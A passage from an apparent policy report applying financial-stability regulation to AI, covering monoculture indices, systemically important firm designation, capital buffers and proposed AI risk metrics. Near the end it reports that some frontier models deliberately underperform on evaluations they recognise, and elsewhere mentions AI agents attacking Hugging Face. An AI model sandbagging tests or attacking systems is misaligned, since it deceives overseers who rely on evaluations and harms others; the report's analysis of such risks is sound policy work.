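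The design deals well with uncertainty about who should respond. It is weaker on detection, because a voluntary system depends on companies reporting their own problems, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to stay out. Mehta also acknowledges that a government coordinator with this much information could use it to spy on companies' capabilities or to punish those out of political favour. He proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data, and sunset clauses that would end the system unless legislators periodically renewed it.

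Mehta concedes that nobody yet has the data needed to map the links between AI developers. Banks reported to regulators for decades before anyone could measure how interconnected they were, and he sees his pipeline as the way to start collecting equivalent data on developers. He also notes that no market continually reprices the risk an AI developer poses, which rules out an AI version of SRISK for now. Even if every developer had listed shares, their prices would be a poor guide to that risk, because shareholders might profit from a model that harms other people, whereas a bank's shareholders lose money in the event that supervisors fear.

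### The AI Monoculture Index

In one area, the use of AI by investors, the data are good enough for someone to have tried a numerical index. Meng and Chen, two researchers associated with New York University, propose it in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk: A Unified Model* (2026). Their AI Monoculture Index is the product of three numbers:

Index = adoption × similarity × feedback

The index multiplies adoption, similarity and feedback, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Adoption is the share of institutional investors that trade on AI. Similarity is how closely the AI systems' signals agree, including in their mistakes. Feedback is how strongly AI-driven price changes affect the fundamentals that the systems predict. In this model, widespread AI is harmless if the systems make unrelated errors.

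Meng and Chen estimate the three numbers at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12. They divide the index by price impact, a measure of how far trading moves the price, to get a ratio r. They predict that AI multiplies crash losses by 1/(1 − r). They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make crash losses 18 to 54 percent larger. Doubling r from 0.15 to 0.30 more than doubles the extra loss, from 18 to 43 percent.

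The index leaves out price impact, so two markets with the same score could face quite different crash losses. The three inputs are also uncertain, since Meng and Chen infer each of them indirectly.

| Input | Estimate | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.70 | The trend towards similar portfolios in investment managers' filings | Portfolios can become more similar for other reasons |
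| Similarity | 0.60 | Returns vary 36 percent less among investors classed as AI users than among others | It assumes that AI systems' individual errors are about as large as human investors' errors |
| Feedback | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value | Ordinary learning by investors could produce the same pattern |

The theory behind the index is highly simplified. It has a single risky asset, a competitive market maker who sets the price, and AI traders who all share one source of error. It also assumes that people lose skill as they rely on AI, which is why investors in the simulations take about eight years to converge on AI and more than 15 to go back.

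In the real data, portfolios became modestly more similar. Meng and Chen compared the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million, using a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in 2020. Index funds and the growing weight of a few large technology companies could also raise the score. Meng and Chen control for both, but call their causal evidence suggestive. Their comparison also stops at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so it is little help in assessing the chatbots and agents that worry regulators now. Their minute-by-minute figures for recent crashes are model outputs, not measurements.

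In Meng and Chen's simulations, the worst fall in prices grew from 13.8 percent to 39.8 percent as adoption and similarity rose, while day-to-day volatility, by their account, stayed broadly comparable. If markets behave like this, a supervisor who watches volatility will miss the build-up. However, they also report volatility 48 percent above its baseline in the most extreme case, which a supervisor ought to notice. The index is useful as a list of three things to measure, but its current value is too uncertain to trigger any rule.

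### What financial authorities have found

Financial authorities have so far relied more on judgement than on indices. The December 2025 report by Cecchetti and colleagues, written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, sets eleven existing features of AI against five sources of systemic risk and marks where a feature could make a source worse. In a shorter policy note based on the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues single out five of the features:

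- **Concentration and entry barriers.** A few providers serve a great many financial firms, and switching away from one in trouble is expensive.
- **Model uniformity.** Firms that use similar models are likely to take similar positions and react to news in the same way.
- **Monitoring challenges.** Users and authorities cannot easily tell what a complex system is doing, or which firms depend on it indirectly.
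- **Overreliance and excessive trust.** Good results in calm times encourage people to take more risk and check less, then to abandon the system abruptly when it errs.
- **Speed.** Faster reactions can deepen a fall in prices and leave less time to stop it.

Monitoring challenges are the only existing feature that contributes to all five sources of systemic risk in the advisers' grid. Concentration and uniformity each contribute to four. These scores count links but don't measure their strength, as the report acknowledges, so a feature with two links might be more dangerous than one with four. The advisers also note that the grids of interbank loans in traditional stress tests do not capture model uniformity well. Two banks with no financial connection could still fail together because both relied on the same faulty model to assess borrowers.

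The advisers think that recalibrating existing tools, such as capital and liquidity requirements and the circuit breakers that pause trading, would probably be enough for now. They are more concerned about how much supervisors can see. AI providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU, so European macroprudential authorities have no power to regulate them. The advisers want supervisors to build their own AI systems where possible, because supervisors may otherwise come to depend on the industry's assurances, as happened with complex derivatives before 2007.

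On 28 August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, raised the concern in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. In the summary that the FSB (2026) published, he warned that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across whole markets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as especially worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

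Martin reports that Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once, or a technology they share. Bailey also said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models and urged authorities to support safe release worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. This is a notable request from a financial watchdog because most of the letter's recipients do not supervise the companies that decide whether to release a model.

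The second danger raised in the letter is much closer to what macroprudential authorities already know how to measure. The FSB (2026) press notice says that investors in bonds and shares are using more borrowed money at a time of high valuations, concentrated markets and optimism about AI. This could make a fall in prices worse. Authorities can judge that risk from long records of prices and borrowing, but they have no comparable records of how quickly a new model can find security flaws in banks' software.

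The FSB's guidance for firms is more cautious in scope. In June 2026, the FSB (2026) published draft practices for all types of financial institutions. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not intend them as an international standard or write them to address frontier models, although some would help with such models. The final version followed on 15 October. It contains four practices on company-wide governance and eight on managing AI from first use to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

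The main changes concern agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The FSB now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, and to watch higher-risk uses more closely. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB now tells firms that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

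These practices may well make each bank safer, but most are microprudential. A hundred banks could follow all 12 and still depend on the same model.

To map those dependencies, an authority has to start with what firms know about themselves, and some firms know little. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance in place, so staff had no obvious way to escalate problems. Others had no formal process for approving new uses. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that the regulator plans no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones.

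### Warnings without a crisis to learn from

A central bank can compare today's credit growth with growth in the years before dozens of banking crises. There has never been a systemic AI crisis, so critics can fairly ask how anyone would know what level of an indicator should cause alarm.

Finance also has few systemic crises to study, so researchers have to pool data from many countries and decades to find a pattern. SRISK compensates for this shortage by extrapolating from ordinary trading days to a crisis. This works only if shares behave in a crash roughly as their past movements suggest, which is one reason to doubt its estimates. A long record also does not protect against new kinds of failure, such as that of mortgage securities in 2007.

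Some monitoring needs no crisis data. An authority can count how many banks rely on one model provider, and estimate how long they would take to switch, without knowing how likely the provider is to fail. Smaller failures can also provide some of the missing data. Mengesha and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power as industries where systematic incident monitoring has improved safety. The CrowdStrike outage offers data on how long firms take to recover when they all need the same repair at once.

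Mehta proposes gathering further evidence through exercises in which teams act out the theft of a model by an insider, an attack on a training pipeline, or a sudden jump in capability at several developers. Officials would measure how quickly reports reached the right people and led to action. These exercises would test the response well, but they could not show whether a warning would have come at the right time, because the organisers decide when the emergency begins.

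The objection is a good argument against thresholds, but not against monitoring in general. No one can yet say what value of the monoculture index, or how many developers with the same weakness, should count as dangerous, and a precise-looking number could give what Mehta himself calls "false assurance". Until there is a better record, authorities would do well to use these indicators where a mistake would do little harm, such as in choosing which company to inspect first, and to demand stronger evidence before ordering developers to stop work.

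## Designating systemically important firms and models

Financial authorities cannot watch every firm equally closely, so they name the ones whose failure would do the most damage and hold them to stricter rules. Banks on the worldwide list are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to treat the largest technology companies similarly but gave no criteria for choosing them. Several laws now include such criteria, which differ greatly in what they measure.

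### How the G-SIB score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the scoring method. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy. By design, it excludes how likely the failure is, so a well-run bank and a reckless one with the same activities get the same score.

A bank's overall score is the average of its scores in five categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity and substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for other banks to take over its services if it failed. Each category contains between one and four indicators. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample built around the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000 to get basis points, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The category score is the average of its indicator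 scores, except that two of the four substitutability indicators get half the weight of the other two.

The table scores an invented bank.

| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 3.0% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 3.6%, liabilities 3.2% | 340 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 3.0%, debts to them 2.8%, securities issued 2.6% | 280 |
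| Substitutability | Custody 8.0%, payments 7.0%, underwriting 3.6% (half weight), trading volume 3.6% (half weight) | 620, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 3.6%, hard-to-value assets 1.65%, securities held for trading or sale 2.4% | 255 |
| **Overall** | | **335** |

The Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (the safekeeping of clients' securities) more than it had intended. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 359.

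A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sorts these banks into buckets 100 points wide. Each bucket has a surcharge, extra capital set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, each weighted by its riskiness). Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the list that the FSB published on 25 November 2026.

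| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Five, including HSBC and BNP Paribas |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank and MUFG |

The invented bank belongs in bucket 3. If it has risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, it needs an extra $20 billion of common equity, or shareholders' capital. For American banks, the Federal Reserve sets the surcharge (Gandel 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The Committee leaves the top bucket empty to discourage banks from growing into it. If one does, the Committee will add another bucket above it with a surcharge one percentage point higher.

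The surcharges are based on the idea of equalising banks' expected damage, which is the probability of failure multiplied by its impact. If a G-SIB's failure would do three times as much harm as that of the largest ordinary bank, the G-SIB should be a third as likely to fail. In 2011 the Basel Committee estimated that equalising expected damage would take surcharges of roughly 1 to 8 percent. It chose 1 to 2.5 percent, with 3.5 percent for the empty bucket, so by its own estimate the most important banks may be holding too little capital.

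The score is a share of a total, so it also does not measure the total itself. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change. The method only compares banks with each other, so a supervisor needs other indicators to see whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous.

### How designation has gone wrong

Because the capital requirement rises in steps, a bank can gain by lowering its score to just below a threshold. The invented bank is six points above bucket 2. If it cut its derivatives by a quarter, its complexity score would fall to about 225 and its overall score to 329, which would reduce the common equity it needs by $5 billion. Most of the indicators are year-end balances, so it could let contracts lapse in December and write new ones in January. The Committee publishes the sample totals so that banks can see how their choices affect their scores, but a bank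 can also use them to calculate exactly how much to trim.

Central bank researchers have found that banks shrink the activities that count toward their scores around the turn of the year. In March 2024 the Committee proposed scoring banks on averages over the whole year, but the 2021 standard was still in force in August 2026.

Designations of non-bank companies have been harder to sustain. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. In 2013 and 2014 it designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife, a life insurer, sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, as its own guidance required, and partly because it had ignored what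 designation would cost the company. By October 2018 the council had released the other three.

The judge was applying American administrative law, not judging the economics, but the result conflicts with the Basel method. Regulators impose a surcharge to make failure less likely at the firms whose failure would do the most harm. If a firm can avoid designation by showing that it looks safe today, it will lack that extra protection when it weakens. MetLife's argument also has some force, because a regulator that never considers likelihood can impose heavy costs to prevent a very unlikely failure. It seems better to use likelihood and cost to decide how strict the requirements should be than to decide which firms to designate.

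The council's 2019 guidance told it to deal with risky activities before naming individual companies, and to weigh costs against benefits. In 2023 it dropped those conditions. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring several of them, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026). Under the proposal, the council would designate a company only if rules on activities could not deal with the threat, or were not doing so, and if the expected benefits justified the costs. It would also estimate how likely the company was to get into serious difficulty. A new "off-ramp" would give the company time to fix the problem before the council decided. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) adds that the council would have to consider economic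 growth and economic security. The guidance was still not final at the council's July meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Mehta takes these reversals as a sign that even mature designation regimes are subject to political cycles.

Regulators have a good macroprudential reason to start with activities. The five banks in the earlier example failed together because they held the same bond, so designating the largest would not have helped. But this approach works less well when the danger is a single company that everyone else relies on.

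Silicon Valley Bank is an example of the opposite mistake. It had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, which kept it off the strictest list because Congress had raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018. When the bank failed in March 2023, the authorities had to treat it as systemic after all, using a legal exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. Other banks had similar bond losses and nervous depositors, which a measure of one bank's size does not capture.

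### What the technology thresholds measure

Technology laws draw their lines by computing power, users, revenue or dependence.

| Regime | What it designates | Main measure | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose AI model | Computing power used in training | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision on other criteria |
| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform or search engine | Users | 45 million a month in the EU |
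| California's frontier AI law | A developer | Training compute and revenue | A model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million a year |
| UK critical third parties regime | A supplier to financial firms | Dependence | No fixed number |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A technology supplier to financial firms | Dependence | Several criteria |

Under the AI Act, a model trained with at least 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a large impact on the EU market. Developers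 of designated models have extra duties, such as adversarial testing.

The Digital Services Act sets its user threshold at about a tenth of the EU's population. Platforms above it must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and pay for independent audits. American states have also used revenue as a measure. California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold.

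The British regime comes closest to identifying what a macroprudential authority would want to know, because it defines a critical third party as a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, and it expects the total to stay small (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Three regulators can demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for their critical services. For BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, oversight will cover the critical services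 it supplies to other financial institutions, not all of its business.

The EU had designated 19 suppliers under DORA by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, so the EU and UK lists overlap.

No company whose main business is building AI models is on the British list. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the first four designations, it said specific AI firms might also need to be designated as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

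### Which measure tracks the damage

A bank fails by running out of money, but an AI developer can do damage while its finances are healthy, either because its service stops working or because its model works well and does something harmful. The best measure of systemic importance depends on which of these risks a regulator is worried about.

For outage risk, dependence is the best criterion for designation. Suppose two suppliers have the same revenue and each serve 40 banks, but the banks could replace one in a day and the other in a year. Only the second could stop the banks from working for months. No threshold for training compute would have identified CrowdStrike, a security company, before its 2024 outage, and a revenue threshold of $500 million would have caught it along with many harmless firms. The outage's damage depended on how many organisations ran CrowdStrike's software and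 how long each repair took.

Dependence is also the hardest to measure, because a bank may not know which model its suppliers use. The G-SIB formula would not help much, because it caps the score for the relevant category at 500. A bank that handled all the world's payments, custody, underwriting and trading but scored zero in the other four categories would average 100 across the five, which is below the cut-off. Supervisors would have to use their judgement to add it to the list, and the Committee wants them to override the formula only in exceptional cases.

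Dependence can fail completely as a test of systemic importance when the concern is harmful capabilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need any outside customer to depend on them. Training compute has an advantage in such cases because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a fixed threshold can miss small models that are as capable as older large ones, like the open-source models that caught up with GPT-3. A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. At the tenfold annual growth that Bremmer and Suleyman described, a developer whose largest model is at a hundredth of the threshold will reach it in two years. A threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but the test results should carry more weight than the amount of compute.

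User counts are most useful for harms that affect people individually, such as bad advice from a chatbot. They are misleading for business services, where a single account may belong to a bank that uses the model to serve millions of customers. The AI Act's separate criterion for business users partly fixes this.

Revenue is the weakest of the four. A developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, even if the model is dangerous. Revenue does measure whether a company can afford to comply. That is a sensible reason to exempt small firms, but low revenue is not evidence that they are safe.

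### The model, the service or the firm

Mehta proposes designating an AI laboratory as a "Systemically Important AI Institution" if its failure or compromise would have systemic consequences because of its capabilities, concentration of computing power or integration into other products. Safety requirements would rise with the footprint of the whole laboratory, regardless of any single model's risk. Courts could review designations, and thresholds would move with the industry so that developers could not easily time releases to stay just below them.

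Mehta outlines the tier but gives no figures for any of the three criteria and does not say whether a laboratory must meet one or all of them. He defines the consequences as those for "the AI ecosystem", which, read literally, would exclude a laboratory whose failure hurt hospitals or banks but not other AI developers. In finance, by contrast, harm to the wider economy is what makes a risk systemic. He is also not quite consistent about who is covered, since his comparison with the G-SIB regime includes major computing providers as well as laboratories.

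Still, there are good reasons to designate firms. One security system may protect all of a developer's models, so a thief who gets past it can steal several at once. Designating the firm would also cover the internal systems that Mehta wants to monitor, whereas the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. A regime based on models also gives developers a reason to split their work among several models. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each would all fall below the AI Act's presumption threshold, although together they would have used nine times that amount. The Basel Committee avoids the equivalent problem by scoring each banking group as a whole, including its subsidiaries.

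However, designating a firm does little to manage the risks of a model that anyone can download. If the developer goes bankrupt, the copies keep working and there is no developer left to regulate. Even a developer still in business may know little about how others use its model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, divides the supply chain into developers, deployers who adapt a model for a particular purpose, and users. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know what they want the system to do but may be unaware of its faults. No one in the chain has all of this information, and some risks appear only when the parts interact. If this is right, a regulator that designates only the developer will often seek information about harms from the wrong company.

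Britain designates a company but oversees only its systemic services. This excludes businesses such as Amazon's shop and Google's advertising, which don't affect whether banks can make payments. The approach could also leave a gap, because the designated companies include Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA and Microsoft Ireland Operations, which are regional subsidiaries of American groups. If a fault originates with the parent company, the subsidiary may be able to report it but not repair it. The EU has the same difficulty. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over the cloud providers.

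Whether regulators designate a firm, a model or a service should probably depend on the duty they want to impose. Duties on security and internal use apply to the whole firm, dangerous capabilities have to be tested model by model, and duties to maintain supply apply to the service that customers rely on. This means overlapping lists, which are untidy, but a single list would mean treating a leaked model and a cloud outage as the same problem.

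### Does designation restrain large firms or entrench them?

People who fear entrenchment point to compliance costs, many of which do not grow with company size. If audits, testing and legal work cost $25 million a year, that is 5 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.1 percent for one that earns $25 billion. Mehta calls this a compliance moat because only large laboratories can afford to comply.

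Designation may also give a firm a competitive advantage. The Basel Committee warns that the implicit guarantee behind banks that are too big to fail distorts competition. Governments have made no comparable promise to AI developers, but a bank choosing between two cloud suppliers might well prefer the one that three regulators already watch. If enough banks did so, designation would increase the dependence it was supposed to manage. All four of the first British designees publicly welcomed the decision, whereas MetLife challenged its designation in court. It is unclear from the British firms' statements whether they value resilience or perhaps see the regime as a small burden that looks good to customers.

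The case for restraint is that designation can make growth more expensive. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in 2026 and will need a surcharge of 2 percent instead of 1.5 from January 2028, while MUFG moved down and its surcharge fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. On this view, G-SIBs, unlike their smaller rivals, pay for some of the danger their size creates for others. Size thresholds protect small firms in technology too. A start-up that earns $10 million a year is far below California's threshold, so the burden in the example above falls on mid-sized developers that have just crossed it. Mehta would soften that step by making requirements proportional to capability, and would help smaller developers with grants, free compliance software and regulatory sandboxes, where they can experiment under supervision.

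Evidence from banking gives only modest support to the claim that designation restrains firms' growth. Gandel reports that the list of global systemically important banks has had the same 29 members since 2023 and that JPMorgan again ranked first. The capital surcharge has not led the largest banks to shrink enough to leave the list, though they might have grown even larger without it. The technology regimes are too new to provide better evidence.

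A G-SIB's surcharge rises in steps with its systemic importance, so becoming more important keeps costing the bank more. The AI Act's extra duties, by contrast, begin at a single threshold and have no tiers above it, and Britain has only one category of critical third party. Once a company has paid the initial cost of complying with either regime, further growth spreads that cost over more revenue. For designation to restrain the largest AI developers, the requirements would have to keep rising with the damage their failure could do, as Mehta proposes.

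## Safety requirements that rise with risk

Bank regulators make capital requirements rise with risk in two ways. Risk weights require a bank with risky assets to hold more capital than a safer bank of the same size, and the countercyclical buffer requires all banks to hold more when lending across the economy looks excessive. Mehta has designed AI counterparts to both and worked through a numerical example, which makes his proposal easier to test than most.

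### Risk weights

If regulators set capital as a flat share of total assets, a government bond would need as much capital as a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant. The loan pays more interest, so banks would shift towards riskier lending. Regulators therefore multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and set the capital requirement as a share of the weighted total. The table shows this calculation for an invented bank, using simplified weights.

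| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $40 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
| Business loans | $20 billion | 100% | $20 billion |
| **Total** | **$100 billion** | | **$40 billion** |

The first Basel standards set a minimum of 8 percent, so this bank needs $3.2 billion of capital. If it sold half its government bonds and lent the money to businesses, its total assets would still be $100 billion, but it would need $4.8 billion of capital.

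The weights are only estimates. Starting with Basel II, the second version of the standards, regulators let some banks calculate risk with their own models, which gave those banks a reason to prefer models that made their assets look safe.

### The countercyclical buffer

Risk weights also do little about booms, when loans look safer than they are. Basel III added the countercyclical buffer to address this problem. Its size depends on total borrowing in a country, regardless of the condition of any one bank.

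The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains the calculation. An authority adds up all credit to households and non-financial companies, including credit from lenders that are not banks, and divides it by GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap, and a simple rule turns it into a suggested buffer:

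- If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.
- If the gap is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose credit stands at 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent. The gap of 6 points is halfway between the two thresholds, so the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent. The bank in the table would need another $500 million.

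The Committee chose this indicator after comparing it with several others. House and share prices rose above trend before crises but fell back well before banks got into trouble, so relying on them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits gave good warning in the United States and Britain before 2007 and in Spain before its troubles of the early 1990s, but performed poorly elsewhere. Low loan losses were unsuitable because using them would have set very high buffers near the start of every expansion. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, while accepting some criticisms of how it is measured.

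One of those problems is that the credit-to-GDP gap can widen because GDP has fallen. For example, a country with credit of $150 billion and GDP of $100 billion has a ratio of 150 percent. If the trend ratio is 146 percent, the gap is 4 points and the suggested buffer is about 0.6 percent. If a sudden recession then cuts GDP by 5 percent and the trend barely moves, the ratio rises to 158 percent and the suggested buffer rises to the full 2.5 percent, just when banks need relief. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) therefore tells authorities to treat the gap as a starting point and to explain what other evidence they used.

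European authorities have used this freedom extensively. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* found that these authorities follow neither the Basel guide nor the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. They may have good local reasons, but banks will find it hard to anticipate a buffer that no published indicator explains. Officials are also left free to give in to their usual reluctance to tighten the rules in a boom.

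### A cushion and a brake

The buffer's main purpose is to help banks absorb losses and keep lending in a slump. Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase but can cut the rate immediately. The extra capital may also slow credit growth in a boom by making loans more expensive, which the Basel Committee calls a "positive side benefit".

Spain tried something similar years before Basel III. From 2000, Spanish banks had to set aside part of their profits in good times against losses that had not yet shown up on any particular loan, and they could draw on this fund in bad times. The amount depended on each bank's mix of loans, so some banks had to set aside much more than others. Researchers could therefore compare how different banks lent to the same company. The company's need for money was the same at each bank, so if the banks that had to set aside more also cut its credit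 more, the rule was the likely reason.

*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) found that in bad times, a bank capital buffer one percentage point larger raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

The rule did much less to restrain lending during the boom. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), an earlier version of the same study, found that when the rule arrived in 2000, banks that had to set aside more did cut their lending. But three quarters later the affected firms had as much credit as before, apparently because they had found other lenders. Switching was far harder in the crisis, when the rate at which banks granted loans to new customers fell by almost 30 percent, so it mattered a great deal whether a firm's existing bank had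 a full buffer. The buffers softened the credit crunch but had not prevented the boom that led to it, and Spain's economy still shrank by 3.7 percent in 2009 and unemployment rose above 23 percent.

British evidence gives more support to the idea that raising capital requirements slows lending. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied the years 1998 to 2007, when the British regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 percent. The regulator had microprudential reasons for these minimums, mostly how well banks ran their systems, but on average they happened to rise and fall with the economy. Banks that faced a higher minimum met it by shrinking their loan books, and the study found no sign that they raised new capital instead.

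Some of the lending simply moved. Foreign banks' branches in Britain answered to regulators at home, so the British minimums did not apply to them. When tighter requirements cut regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percent, lending growth at the branches competing with them rose by about 3 percent. The branches were much smaller, with average quarterly lending of £630 million against £9.5 billion at a regulated bank, but there were 173 of them and only 104 regulated banks. The share of the restraint that leaked away was therefore:

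3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

Aiyar and colleagues treat a third as a lower bound, since companies can also borrow from lenders abroad or sell bonds. They also warn against applying the figure to other countries, because the size of the leak depends on how many unregulated lenders a country has.

To reduce this leakage, Basel III has each country's regulator apply other countries' buffers to its own banks' loans in those countries. A bank with 60 percent of its relevant loans in a country with a 2 percent buffer, and the rest in a country with none, has a buffer of 1.2 percent wherever its head office is. These rules don't cover lenders that are not banks.

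The countercyclical buffer was first widely used in a downturn in 2020, when many countries released it in response to the pandemic. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1 percent to zero that March. The effect of these releases is hard to isolate because governments were guaranteeing business loans and central banks were lending heavily in the same weeks. An authority can release only what it has built up, and the United States had nothing to release because it had kept its rate at zero.

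The pandemic was also a shock that no measure of credit could have predicted. Current Basel guidance allows for such shocks with a "positive neutral" buffer, which authorities can keep in place in ordinary times and release when a shock hits. Releasing the buffer might also encourage lending in a slump, because some banks are reluctant to run down their capital until a regulator explicitly permits it.

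The evidence that capital buffers absorb losses is stronger than the evidence that they slow lending. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the buffer for AI, because the slowing effect is the one that transfers most easily. Extra testing can make an accident less likely, but it does not create a reserve to absorb the damage if one happens.

### Three metrics for AI

Mehta would attach requirements to models that AI developers use internally, and he measures each model in three ways. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) takes the place of risk-weighted assets. It estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

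ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry so far. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for any model above a certain capability. He would also have officials recalculate the score whenever a developer connected a model to something new.

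Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

CRTH = the sum, over all groups of testers, of hours × independence × access

Independence ranges from just above 0 to 1. Access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those with a generous allowance of ordinary queries and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer would. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. He also says he weights hours by the testers' capability, but the formula has no term for capability, so a novice's hour counts as much as an expert's.

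The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and uses its tools with restraint when testers pressure it or give it long tasks. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results. A high score also proves little if the model can tell it is being tested, and he cites evidence that some frontier models deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise.

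### The Model X example

Mehta applies the metrics to "Model X", a hypothetical AI agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large laboratory. All the thresholds are illustrative, and he expects a pilot to replace them.

Model X took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself, so Mehta sets its autonomy at 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. He sets its reach at 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. This is higher than for a sealed system because Model X writes code into an automated pipeline that feeds the company's products.

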